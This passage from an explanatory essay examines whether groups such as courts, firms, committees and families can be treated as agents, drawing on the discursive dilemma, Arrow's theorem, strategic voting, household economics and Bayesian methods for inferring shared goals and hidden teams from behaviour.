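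A group can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. With k propositions to vote on, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k rules out inconsistency. For three propositions, more than two thirds of the members must agree, so a three-member court would need unanimity. However, the group would often have no view, and List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way would be unable to get anything done.

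The remaining practical option is to give up systematicity by deciding some questions first and letting the answers determine the rest, as a court does when it votes on the premises. Members may disagree about which questions should come first, since one person's premise can be another's conclusion. But List and Pettit consider the method a successful way to make a group rational where members can agree on the priorities, and the argument for group agents relies heavily on it. A group that uses it can end up with a view that most of its members reject.

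The problem also builds up over time. In an example from the same paper, a party decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose this, but if the party won't borrow, it cannot keep all three positions. Its earlier votes limit what it can coherently decide, even if no member has changed their mind. Forecasting the September decision from a poll of members would also require knowing whether the party treats its earlier votes as binding.

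### When coherent members form no coherent group

The court could at least choose a procedure and reach a coherent position. Some groups have no stable preference to discover. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the simplest case. Suppose a company has spare cash, and its three directors rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
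|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | expand | pay a dividend | repay debt |
| Ben | pay a dividend | repay debt | expand |
| Carla | repay debt | expand | pay a dividend |

Ana, Ben and Carla make up a board. Ana would most like to expand, then pay a dividend, then repay debt. Ben would most like to pay a dividend, then repay debt, then expand. Carla would most like to repay debt, then expand, then pay a dividend. The board therefore prefers expansion to the dividend, the dividend to repayment, and repayment to expansion, each by two votes to one. It has no favourite, because for each option there is another that a majority prefers.

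A chair who puts two options to the vote and then sets the winner against the third can obtain any result by choosing which pair goes first. If the first vote is between expansion and the dividend, expansion wins and then loses to repayment. Starting with the dividend against repayment leads to expansion, and starting with repayment against expansion leads to the dividend. In each case the minutes will show a clear decision. An outsider could reasonably take that decision as evidence of what the company wants, but it is evidence of what the chair wants or of the order in which the votes happened to be held.

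If each director were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the board would face a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen. Under the same assumption, cycles become more common as the number of options grows. Boards whose members differ mainly along one dimension, such as how much risk they will accept, usually avoid cycles.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that replacing majority voting does not solve the problem. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and set four requirements. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. The group's ranking must be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that any rule that meets all four makes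 one member a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

In a sequel to their first paper, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with earlier results on preferences. Their theorem resembles Arrow's in that systematicity includes a version of his last requirement. Arrow's theorem concerns what a group wants and theirs concerns what it believes, so together they cover both kinds of state that an agent needs. Neither kind can come from a procedure that treats all members and all questions alike.

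Both theorems show that rational members do not automatically make a rational group, so when a group is coherent, something about how it is organised must explain why. Defenders of group agents regard whatever explains the coherence as the beginning of a group mind, while critics regard it as a rule of procedure. Neither theorem shows that groups cannot be agents.

### The consumer who stands for everyone

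Economists have often avoided this problem by modelling all the consumers in a national economy as one "representative" consumer, who always chooses the best affordable option according to a fixed set of preferences. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified even if every real consumer chooses that way.

The argument rests on results that Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel proved in the 1970s. A consumer's excess demand is what they want to have at given prices minus what they already own. Summed over a population, excess demand varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero because everyone keeps to a budget. Debreu showed that, as long as no price gets too close to zero, any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some population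 of textbook consumers. A population's choices can therefore be inconsistent. It can choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which none of its members would do.

A representative consumer that fits the data may stop fitting once something changes. Kirman describes Kupiec and Sharpe's model of a stock market in which the authorities tighten margin requirements, the rules on how much of their own money investors must put up when they buy shares on credit. The change affects only some investors. The market has one representative investor before the change and a different one after it, so the first one's reaction to the new rule differs from the market's.

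The oddest of Kirman's cases is a numerical example that Michael Jerison worked out in 1984, with two consumers who each receive a fixed share of total income. The representative consumer makes exactly the choices that the two make in total, yet it prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, while both consumers prefer *b* to *a*. Anyone who used the representative consumer's preferences to choose between policies leading to *a* and *b* would pick the one that both consumers like less.

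A population will behave like one consumer under special conditions, such as when everyone has identical tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* shows that a representative's preferences can have the same structure as the population's only under conditions that are also very restrictive. People's utility must be linear in what they receive, and whatever distinguishes one person's preferences from another's, such as their attitude to risk, must enter as a separate additive term.

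Kirman's consumers have no board or voting procedure and do not need to justify their decisions to anyone, so these results are not direct evidence against treating a firm or a court as an agent. But they weaken one kind of evidence for it. List's case for group agents, described above, relies partly on social scientists' success in modeling firms and states as rational actors. According to Kirman, economists adopted the representative consumer because they wanted models with a single stable equilibrium and could not derive one from realistic individuals. A model that treats a group as one agent can therefore become popular for reasons unrelated to whether the group is one.

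Kirman adds that when such a model fails a test, it is hard to know whether the hypothesis about behaviour is wrong or the mistake is to assume a single decision-maker. A predictor would have the same difficulty with a company whose conduct did not match its supposed aims.

### Does it matter who in a family gets the money?

Families provide an unusually clean test of whether a small group acts as one agent. The traditional economic model says that they do. A family spends as if it were maximising a single utility function, whether because its members agree or because one of them decides. It follows that only the family's total income should affect what it buys. If *p* stands for prices and the husband and wife have incomes *h* and *w*, the model says that spending on any good has the form

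x = f(p, h + w)

Suppose (with invented figures) that a husband brings in £150 a week and a wife £50. If £10 of the husband's income goes to the wife instead, the total is still £200, so purchases of men's, women's and children's clothes should stay the same. But if the two have different aims and whoever holds the money has more say, purchases should shift.

Comparing families in which wives earn more with families in which they earn less would not settle the question, because a woman with a higher income may also work longer hours, need different clothes or have married a different kind of man. The economists Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales therefore studied a change that families had not chosen. In the late 1970s the British government replaced child allowances that had partly gone to fathers with a substantial payment to mothers. They used the Family Expenditure Survey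 to compare household spending before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because it is usually obvious whether a garment is for a man, a woman or a child.

They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's when the money changed hands. Later work on the same reform covered a much wider range of goods and again found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense. It found no similar shift among married couples without children, whom the reform did not affect. A general change in fashion or prices would probably have shown up among those couples too.

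Economists who studied later changes in the level of the benefit found that parents did spend it differently from other income, but at the margin they spent it on goods for adults. This raises doubts about whether paying mothers always helps children, but it doesn't support the single-utility model, in which the source of income has no effect on how it is spent.

Passing the test would have been weaker evidence than failing it, because partners with separate aims can also pass. *Distributional Effects in Household Models* analyses two partners who do not cooperate and who decide separately how much to contribute to things they both enjoy, such as heating or a garden. In general, there is at most one thing to which both contribute. When there is one, small transfers between the partners do not change what the household buys, because each adjusts their contribution to offset the other's. Over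 that range, the household looks exactly like one with a single budget and a single set of aims.

Most of these records describe households rather than people. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) explains that researchers usually measure welfare by household, for practical reasons, and assume that members share equally because they cannot observe who gets what. If parents spend child benefit on their children, this assumption understates how much the benefit helps the children. A system trained on such data would almost always see the household treated as a single unit. It would need something like the British reform to learn that the household's members have different aims.

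### The argument that group agents are indispensable

The dilemma has convinced many philosophers that some groups, unlike economies and many families, are agents that we cannot do without. Their argument has three steps:

1. A group's attitudes can differ from the attitudes of all its members.
2. Many different arrangements of members and their attitudes can produce the same behaviour by the group.
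3. An explanation in terms of the group's attitudes therefore tells us something that an explanation in terms of its members misses.

If the third step is correct, List can further argue that we have grounds to think something is real when we need it in our explanations. But the third step alone would justify including the group's beliefs and aims among a predictor's latent variables.

In the original court, one of the three judges did think the defendant liable. List and Pettit give an example that supports the first premise more strongly. The three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts that the danger is serious, another that the guard would work, and the third that the loss is bearable. Each condition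 gets two votes out of three, so if the company votes on each condition separately, it gives up the pay rise, even though all three employees think it shouldn't.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that such cases occur but denies that they reveal an extra agent. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), he discusses a similar court in which every judge thinks the defendant innocent but the panel finds the defendant guilty. Ludwig thinks the puzzle comes from using "find" in two senses. In one sense, to find someone guilty is to conclude from the evidence that they did it, which none of the judges does. In the other, it is to produce an official verdict by a joint procedure, which no judge could do alone.

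Ludwig compares this to four people lifting a piano. "We lifted the piano" can mean that there was one lifting, to which each of us and nobody else contributed, without implying that any one of us lifted it. Similarly, "the three judges found the defendant guilty" means that there was one official finding, to which each judge contributed. The panel does not need an intention of its own, because each judge intends from the start that the three of them will convict if each point gets a majority of yes votes and acquit otherwise. When the votes come in, each judge therefore intends that they convict together, while still privately believing that the defendant is innocent.

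Given each judge's votes and the court's procedure, the verdict follows with certainty, and adding "the court believes the defendant is guilty" does not improve the prediction. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a group mind from the verdict alone. However, in the terms of the previous section, *m* (the members' beliefs and aims) and *r* (the roles and rules) predict the verdict only together. The dilemma therefore fails to establish a group agent, but it also counts against a purely individual-level explanation that leaves out the rules.

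Ludwig's argument also applies only to sentences about what several people do together. Ludwig considers a thought experiment in which the people of China are organised to work like a brain and control a human body. Ludwig responds that if such an organisation is enough for agency, the whole system is an individual agent, and sentences about it aren't about the people at all. The analysis leaves open whether a real company is organised in that way.

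Pettit and List agree with Ludwig more than one might expect. On a web page about the project, *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes group agency as having "'individualistic' foundations". He and Pettit think that nothing happens in a group except through its members and the way they are organised. But they claim that we cannot read off the group's view on a question from its members' views on that same question. To know that the employees' company will give up the pay rise, we have to know what the employees think about electrical safety and household budgets, and the rule that connects these opinions to the decision. They argue that it is simpler to keep track of what the company has accepted than to track all of this.

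### Many benches, one ruling

We can confirm the second premise with the three judges. As we saw, 16 of their 64 possible combinations of views lead to liability if the court votes on the premises. Describing each judge's view of both premises takes six yes-or-no answers, or six bits. Describing the court's position on the premises takes two. If later events depend only on that position, because lower courts follow it or lawyers redraft contracts to fit it, the other four bits do not improve the prediction.

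Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson defended this kind of explanation with the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass when it cracked, but if it had not, another would have. Explaining the crack by the boiling therefore includes information that a report of that one molecule would leave out. Likewise, it may be true that the court found the defendant liable because Judge 1 voted for the validity of the contract. But if Judge 1 had been ill and a substitute had reached the same result by another route, everything that followed would have been the same.

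Many different arrangements of members can produce the same group position. This is a reason to represent something at the level of the group, but that might be only the current state of its rules and rulings, not an agent. Similarly, many sequences of goals lead to a score of two-one, and only the score matters for deciding who goes through to the next round. A predictor should therefore keep track of the score, even though the score has no aims. There is reason to represent the group as an agent only if its positions work together as beliefs and aims do, so that accepting one thing leads the group to accept, reject or do another.

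Kirman also warns that a summary may hold only until something disturbs the people it summarises. Suppose a court upholds a type of contract by two votes to one, and one of the majority judges then retires. If the court treats its own rulings as binding, its position still predicts its decisions. Otherwise, the two-bit summary is out of date, and someone who had kept the six bits could predict its decisions better.

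A companion to the realist argument runs in the other direction. As the three judges show, the same members with the same opinions can produce different group positions under different procedures. Deborah Tollefsen concludes from this that explanations in terms of a group's own intentional states are adequate. The case does show that members' opinions alone don't determine the group's position. But, as in Ludwig's answer, the difference in procedure fully explains the different positions.

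### Members who know how the votes will count

So far the judges and employees have all voted as they really think. The philosopher Lars Moen argues that the case for group agents fails at this point. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021), a three-member committee must decide whether to give an academic tenure, and has agreed to grant it only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is good at both. B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the candidate is a poor researcher but a good teacher.

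If all three vote sincerely, the candidate gets tenure under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one. This dependence on procedure made the group seem to form its own view. But if B and C know roughly how the others will vote and care most about the decision, they can vote strategically under the premise-based procedure. B, who objects only to the candidate's teaching, can also vote against the research, and C, who objects only to the research, can also vote against the teaching. Both premises then fail and the candidate is denied tenure, just as in a direct vote on tenure.

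Moen argues that the same is true if the members care most about the reasons. B and C will then vote for tenure under the conclusion-based procedure, so that the committee accepts the premises they believe.

| | All vote sincerely | B and C care most about the reasons | B and C care most about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on the premises | tenure | tenure | no tenure |
| Committee votes on the conclusion | no tenure | tenure | no tenure |

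When members vote strategically, the two rows are the same. Moen finds that a third procedure, which gives the group the coherent position closest to its members' expressed views, makes no difference either. The outcome depends on what the members care about. If so, information about how the committee makes its judgments coherent would not improve a predictor that already represented what the members care about, and there would be no autonomous group reasoning to represent.

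The result for members who care about the decision is convincing, and it probably describes many committees. The result for members who care about the reasons is less convincing. If B votes for tenure, the committee will say that the candidate is a good researcher, but also a good teacher, which B thinks is false. B has a clear motive to do this only if B cares more about getting the research recognised than about getting the teaching right.

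Strategic voting can also lead a group to deny what all its members believe. Moen imagines a party of three members who all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The party will support cutting emissions only if it judges that these gases cause warming, that the cuts would not harm the economy, and that they would not intolerably restrict liberty. One member worries about the economy, another about liberty, and both oppose the policy. Unsure how the others will vote, these two vote against every premise to be safe, so the party denies that greenhouse gases cause warming. In an earlier paper, Moen had concluded from such cases that treating groups as agents will not help us explain or predict what they do. We expect an agent to believe what the available evidence plainly shows unless something in its surroundings has misled it, and nothing has misled this party.

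An observer might still predict the party's behavior quite well by taking the intentional stance, since an agent that wanted to avoid emissions cuts and would say whatever helped would behave in much the same way. The party's statement on warming is a communication act, and a predictor need not treat it as the party's belief, just as it need not take a company's press release at face value. Moen's example is a strong objection to inferring a group's beliefs from its announcements and a weaker one to ascribing aims to the group, although the aim in this case plainly belongs to two of its members.

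List and Pettit knew about strategic voting and had suggested remedies, which Moen examines. Franz Dietrich and List proved that among procedures that handle any combination of views on connected questions, always give coherent results and respond to votes in the right direction, only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation. A group could remove its members' motive to lie by matching the procedure to what they care about, for example by voting on the premises when they care most about the reasons. But as Moen points out, their preferences would still determine the result.

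List and Pettit also suggest changing what members care about, by creating an ethos in which colleagues approve of sincere votes and disapprove of tactical ones. This would require members to know one another's real opinions, to want one another's approval and to receive it for honesty. Moen doubts that honesty would win approval, because in most of the examples a majority votes tactically and gets the result it wants, so few people are left to disapprove. According to Moen, List and Pettit admit that they have difficulty seeing how to bring about the right preferences.

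Moen concedes that if members preferred to vote honestly on every question, the group's attitudes would depend on its method of resolving conflicts, the group would control its own attitudes, and we would have to treat it as an agent to understand it. For Moen, whether a committee is an agent therefore depends partly on how honestly its members vote, which can vary from one body to another. Moen argues from incentives rather than from a count of how people have voted. Judges who must publish reasons and will face the same legal questions again next year have more to lose from a tactical vote than members of a tenure committee who vote by secret ballot.

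For groups without a fixed procedure, Pettit prefers that members take a preliminary vote, notice where the results conflict and discuss which position to give up. Pettit and List see these members as parts of a group mind that is reflecting on its own attitudes. Moen sees people bargaining, each considering what the others will do, and thinks ordinary decision theory explains the outcome. The two descriptions lead to different predictions in a case like that of the party with its promises on tax and defence. If members treat the promises as binding in September even when they could get more of what they want by quietly dropping one, the record predicts the decision better than their preferences do. An individualist would then have to add that each member wants the party to keep its promises, but that preference makes sense only to someone who already thinks of the party itself as having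 made them.

Moen's explanation also needs information that is often missing: each member's real opinion on every premise, what each cares about most, and what each expects the others to do. Committee minutes typically record only that the committee considered the candidate's research and teaching and resolved not to recommend tenure. A predictor with only the minutes would have to infer at least nine hidden facts about three people to explain one sentence. It might do better to represent the committee's standards for tenure as a single variable, even if Moen is right that only the members have such standards.

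## Inferring a shared goal from what a group does

A committee's minutes record its decisions, often over many years and under several leaders, but rarely what each member wanted. A predictor can use the minutes to judge whether one variable for the group explains the decisions better than separate variables for its leaders.

### Nine decisions under three chiefs

A hypothetical firm has had three chief executives in succession. During each one's tenure, three smaller rivals came up for sale, and the firm decided whether to buy each one. The group hypothesis is that the firm has one lasting tendency to buy, whoever is in charge. The individual hypothesis is that each chief executive has a personal tendency, which the firm follows.

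Let θ be the probability that the firm buys when it gets the chance. Nobody knows θ beforehand, so we give it a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The group hypothesis has one θ for all nine decisions. The individual hypothesis has three independent ones, each covering three decisions. If a single θ governs n decisions, the probability of a particular sequence with k purchases is

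∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Counting gives the same result without the integral. With a uniform prior, every total from 0 to n purchases is equally likely, as are all sequences with the same total. Nine decisions have ten possible totals, and only one sequence has nine purchases, so its probability under the group hypothesis is 1/10. One chief's three decisions have four possible totals, so three purchases have a probability of 1/4. For three such chiefs in a row, the probability is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. The record is therefore 6.4 times as probable under the group hypothesis. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the group hypothesis now has a probability of 86 per cent.

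Now suppose that the first chief always buys, the second never does, and the third always does. There are 84 ways to arrange six purchases and three refusals, so the group hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of 1/840. The individual hypothesis still gives it 1/64, because each chief is consistent. The sequence is therefore about 13 times as probable under the individual hypothesis.

| First, second and third chief | One lasting tendency | Three personal tendencies | Factor |
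|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes yes, yes yes yes, yes yes yes | 1/10 | 1/64 | 6.4 for the group |
| yes yes yes, no no no, yes yes yes | 1/840 | 1/64 | 13 for the individuals |
| yes yes no, yes yes no, yes yes no | 1/840 | 1/1,728 | 2 for the group |

The last two records both contain six purchases and three refusals. They favour different hypotheses because one chief made all three refusals in the first, while each of the three chiefs made one in the second.

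The hypothesis that each chief has a separate tendency does worse than the hypothesis of one shared tendency, even though three chiefs who all love acquisitions would explain the nine purchases perfectly well. It does worse because it also gave substantial probability to many sequences that didn't occur, such as those in which the chiefs disagree. Bayes' rule thus penalises the extra variables even if the prior doesn't. The nine purchases take 3.3 bits to describe with one tendency and 6 bits with three.

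Reversals are much stronger evidence than agreement. If each chief makes ten decisions instead of three, and all 30 are purchases, the record favours the group by a factor of 43. If the first chief always buys, the second never does and the third always does, the record favours the individuals by a factor of about 700,000. Something else, such as interest rates, may have changed at the same time as the chief.

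The strength of the evidence also depends on what we knew about chief executives beforehand. Suppose people in this industry typically accept nine offers in ten, and the prior for each θ reflects this (with density 9θ⁸). Nine purchases then favour the group by a factor of only about 1.2. Agreement between successive leaders is strong evidence for the group only on questions where we would have expected them to differ. Researchers have made such comparisons using leaders who died in office and managers who moved between firms.

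### A rule would leave the same record

A group can have a lasting tendency without having a matching goal. The firm may want to dominate its market, or its head office may have a manual instructing it to buy any rival that costs less than five times its annual profit. If all nine rivals were that cheap, either would lead to nine purchases.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a Bayesian test for telling the two apart. They describe a "device" directly by how it responds to each input and an "agent" by the goal its actions serve. Neither description has to be perfectly reliable. With a uniform prior on each description's reliability, both give the formula above when a system repeatedly faces the same yes-or-no choice. The nine purchases have a probability of 1/10 under both descriptions, so they are no evidence about whether the firm has a goal or follows a rule.

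Varied circumstances break the tie. Suppose the nine decisions concern nine different situations, each with two options, and the firm always picks the option that would help it dominate the market. The goal still gives this record a probability of 1/10. A device with a separate response for each situation has a 1/2 chance of picking that option each time, so it gives the record a probability of (1/2)⁹, or 1/512. The record therefore favours the goal by a factor of 51. If the predictor began with four equally likely candidate goals, the factor would still be about 13. A single general instruction, such as "do whatever increases our market share", may also cover all nine situations, but it is hardly different from a goal.

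Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The test compared devices, which react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, with agents, which head for one of the balloons. It favoured a device when the triangle went in circles or followed the walls, and an agent, by a factor of about 900, when the triangle went straight to a balloon. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system can pursue a goal quite inefficiently and still pass. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the original experiments used only small grids.

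In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model with a single fixed goal explained this worse than a device model did, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it far better. A defender of the group hypothesis could similarly say that the firm whose purchases stopped under the second chief changed its goal twice. But there are 28 ways to place two changes among nine decisions, and the individual hypothesis predicts that they will come when a new chief arrives.

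In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test like this considers only what a system actually did. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't adapt if somebody widens the pipe. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

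They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, gets there with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, choosing right gives it only a 0.3 chance of the cheese, and choosing left gives it 0.7. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice will now choose left to end up on the right, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep choosing right. Psychologists use related tests on real animals. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), experimenters move the water in a maze, and a rat that soon stops running to the old place is probably acting on a goal instead of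 a habit.

For the firm, the counterpart would be a ban on further acquisitions. The manual has no instruction for this, so a firm that merely follows it will stop. If the firm wants to dominate its market, we should expect it to try other means, such as cutting prices until small rivals close or signing exclusive contracts with distributors. An individualist can answer that the current chief, rather than the firm, wants to dominate the market. The best evidence for a group goal would therefore be a series of chiefs with different personal views who each find new means to the same end when circumstances change. A failure to adapt counts against a goal only if the people deciding knew that circumstances had changed.

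Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model builds a tower of blocks, the tower falls, and the model can either give up or start again. Starting again suggests a goal. A second test counts how often a model repeats a measurement, but the paper warns that a language model that keeps repeating it may merely be stuck in a loop. Similarly, a company that applies for the same permit every year after each refusal may be determined to get it, or may be reapplying out of routine.

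Whether a rule counts as part of an agent also depends on where one draws the boundary. Kenton and colleagues note that if somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the system that includes both the thermostat and the process that created it is. Similarly, the firm's manual is not an agent, but the firm may be one if its people would rewrite the manual whenever it stopped serving their common aim. Someone who observed the firm for only one quarter could see it as just following rules, even if ten years of observation would make it look like an agent.

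People often combine rules and goals. Le Pargneux, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The trade-off between rule-based thinking and mutual benefit in tacit coordination*, had 252 people make 22,680 choices in a game that required them to coordinate. A model that combined following precedent with reasoning about what would benefit everyone matched their behaviour better than the alternatives. A predictor should probably expect a similar mixture in many firms and committees, and estimate how much weight each part has.

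*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that tests of behaviour depend on definitions of "goal" and "agent" that become hopelessly ambiguous outside simple settings. The firm's purchases could serve market share, size for its own sake or its senior managers' bonuses, and the predictor might list all three as candidates. The paper proposes that goal-directed behaviour may emerge from a system's interaction with its surroundings without any goal stored inside it. A predictor could accept this and still use a goal as a latent variable, as long as the goal kept predicting what the firm does in new situations.

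### Recipes for teams and rivals

The example of the three chiefs compares only two hypotheses, but in a larger group some members may cooperate against others. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) represents such arrangements with Composable Team Hierarchies. The players are in a stochastic game, where their moves, sometimes together with chance, determine their rewards and the situation they face next. Each hierarchy is a procedure for working out how a player will move, built from three operations.

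**Best response** takes one player, treats everyone else's behaviour as given, and finds the moves that bring that player the most reward in the long run. **Joint planning** treats several players as a single "team-agent" that controls them all. It finds the plan that maximises the sum of their rewards, and each player then carries out their own part. **Replace** takes a game and a prediction of how some of the players will play, and produces a smaller game in which those players make no choices and their predicted moves are part of the environment.

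The replace operation connects joint planning and best response by turning the ways of playing they produce into new games. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob and Cat have teamed up against her. The recipe for her behaviour starts with a naive version of Ann, who perhaps moves at random. Replacing Ann with this version leaves a game for Bob and Cat, in which joint planning finds their best plan. Replacing Bob and Cat with that plan then leaves a game for Ann, in which best response finds her moves. Longer recipes can represent more complicated suspicions, such as Ann's belief that Cat is only pretending to cooperate.

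Without joint planning, the recipes reduce to level-K reasoning, an older model from game theory in which each player does what is best for itself, assuming the others reason one step less deeply. Shum and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain why people cooperate when they would do better alone in the situation at hand.

An observer uses the recipes in reverse. For a hypothesis H about how a player relates to the others, the situations s and the player's moves a, Bayes' rule gives

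P(H | s, a) ∝ P(H) · P(a₁ | s₁, H) · … · P(a_T | s_T, H)

and the probability of each move is

P(a | s, H) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(s, a))

Here Q_H is the long-run reward the player can expect from a move if H is true, and β is how reliably players choose the better move. At β = 0 they move at random. Suppose a step towards a stag is worth 2 to a hunter in a team and 1 to a hunter who is not, while a step towards a hare is worth 1 to the hunter in a team and 2 to the other. With β = 1, one step towards the stag multiplies the odds that the hunter is in a team by 2.7, and two steps multiply them by 7.4. With β = 5, a single step multiplies them by 148, because the observer assumes that hunters hardly ever make mistakes.

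The team-agent gets its aims by adding up its members' rewards, so it could not represent the court described earlier, whose official position follows from a procedure and its own past rulings. Shum and colleagues say that their system does not easily capture social norms or punishment either. A predictor would need further operations for these, involving roles and rules.

### Three hunters, two stags and two hares

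Shum and colleagues tested the model with a version of the stag hunt, a standard example of the risks of cooperation. Three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hare stays still and is worth one point to whoever catches it. A stag runs away from nearby hunters, and at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment to catch it and share 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything, so a hunter who catches a hare ends the others' chance of catching a stag.

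The researchers showed 37 people in the United States nine scenes with different layouts, a few moves at a time. In the first experiment, participants used a slider to rate how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. With three pairs and three moments in each scene, this gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model.

The model's answers closely tracked the human ratings, whether all three hunters, two or none were working together. People and the model could often infer the teams from a single move. In one scene, two hunters seemed about to corner a stag until one went for a hare at the last minute, and both the human ratings and the model's answers promptly reversed.

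The model's ratings were more confident than people's and shifted faster. In one scene, people were quicker than the model to conclude that two hunters were cooperating, and the model matched them better when given a higher prior for cooperation. Averaging over all the hypotheses came closer to the human ratings than using only the most likely one, probably because people were often unsure.

In the second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7 over 216 data points, a better fit than that of level-K models, which have no joint planning. So people seem to predict behaviour partly by assuming that some players are acting as a team. The experiments don't show that such predictions are correct for real organisations, because the model was compared with people's expectations and the goals were worth a known number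 of points.

### What happens with more than three hunters

Shum and colleagues warn that the computations "scale poorly with the number of agents". Three hunters can form teams in five ways, but ten can do so in 115,975. Joint planning also becomes harder. Each hunter has five possible moves (four directions or staying put), so a team of three has 125 joint moves to consider at each step, and a team of ten has almost ten million.

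Large groups may require coarser methods that ignore individual mental states. A predictor could also use visible signs of membership, such as dress or language, to rule out most of the possible teams, as people seem to do. This saves time but can produce bias. Documents are full of such signs, including letterheads, job titles and party labels. These show who officially belongs together, but the finance director and the head of sales may share a letterhead and work against each other.

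More recent work has reduced the computation needed to search for teams. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, jointly infer hidden teams and their goals from the agents' movements. In their test, four agents form two teams, each trying to stack certain blocks in a certain order. There are six ways to assign the agents to the two teams and 1,092 possible goals for each team, so there are 6 × 1,092², or 7,154,784, possible combinations of teams and goals.

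The method scores each possible team and goal separately and adds up the scores. If the best possible total for a division into teams is too low, the method discards every hypothesis with that division at once. By the last step it had to construct only ten complete hypotheses, and it ranked them exactly as an exhaustive search did. Running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because the separate scores still took a lot of computation.

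In this test, the method identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average but needed between 6.4 and 7.2 steps to identify both the teams and their goals. It may often be easier to see who is working together than what they are trying to do. But each team had its own set of blocks, which probably made the teams easier to identify early, and the researchers ran only five trials at each level of noise. The shortcut also requires that one team's score not depend on another team's goal. Rival firms would usually violate this condition, since each considers the other's aims when planning its moves.

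### Treating a team as a single mind

Assuming from the start that the team is one agent takes less computation. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, do this for a human and a robot who move through a maze of locked doors to reach one of four coloured gems. The human knows which gem is the goal and can give the robot an instruction. An observer has to infer which gem it is.

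A full model of these two would be complicated. The robot has to guess the goal from the human's words, the human chooses words with the robot's likely guess in mind, and the robot may take that choice into account. Even if the observer tracks only the human's goal, the robot's guess and the human's idea of that guess, four gems give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combinations. Ying and colleagues avoid all this by modelling the pair as "a single group agent" with one goal and one plan, so there are only four possibilities. The posterior for a goal g, given the instruction u and the moves a₁ of the human and a₂ of the robot, is

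P(g | u, a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) · P(u | plan for g) · P(a₁ | plan for g) · P(a₂ | plan for g)

with one factor for each move. The probability of the instruction comes from a language model, GPT-3, which estimates how likely a person with that plan would be to use those words.

In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while a red door and a blue door block the way to the other three. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The model then assigns more probability to the yellow and blue gems, which are near that door. The green gem becomes less likely because the human could reach it without help, and the red gem becomes less likely because it is nearer the red door.

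The researchers compared the model with 120 people, who each watched 10 of 20 animated scenes. Half the people saw the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the researchers withheld the instructions from the model but not from the people, the correlation fell to 0.87. Before anyone in a scene had moved, the model gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. For people, the figures were 0.51 and 0.23.

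Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the human and the robot as sharing one mind, which would leave neither any reason to tell the other the plan. They defend the model as a resource-rational approximation, meaning that it gives up some accuracy to save a lot of computation. This is a good reason to use a group goal for prediction, even on the assumption that only the members have minds.

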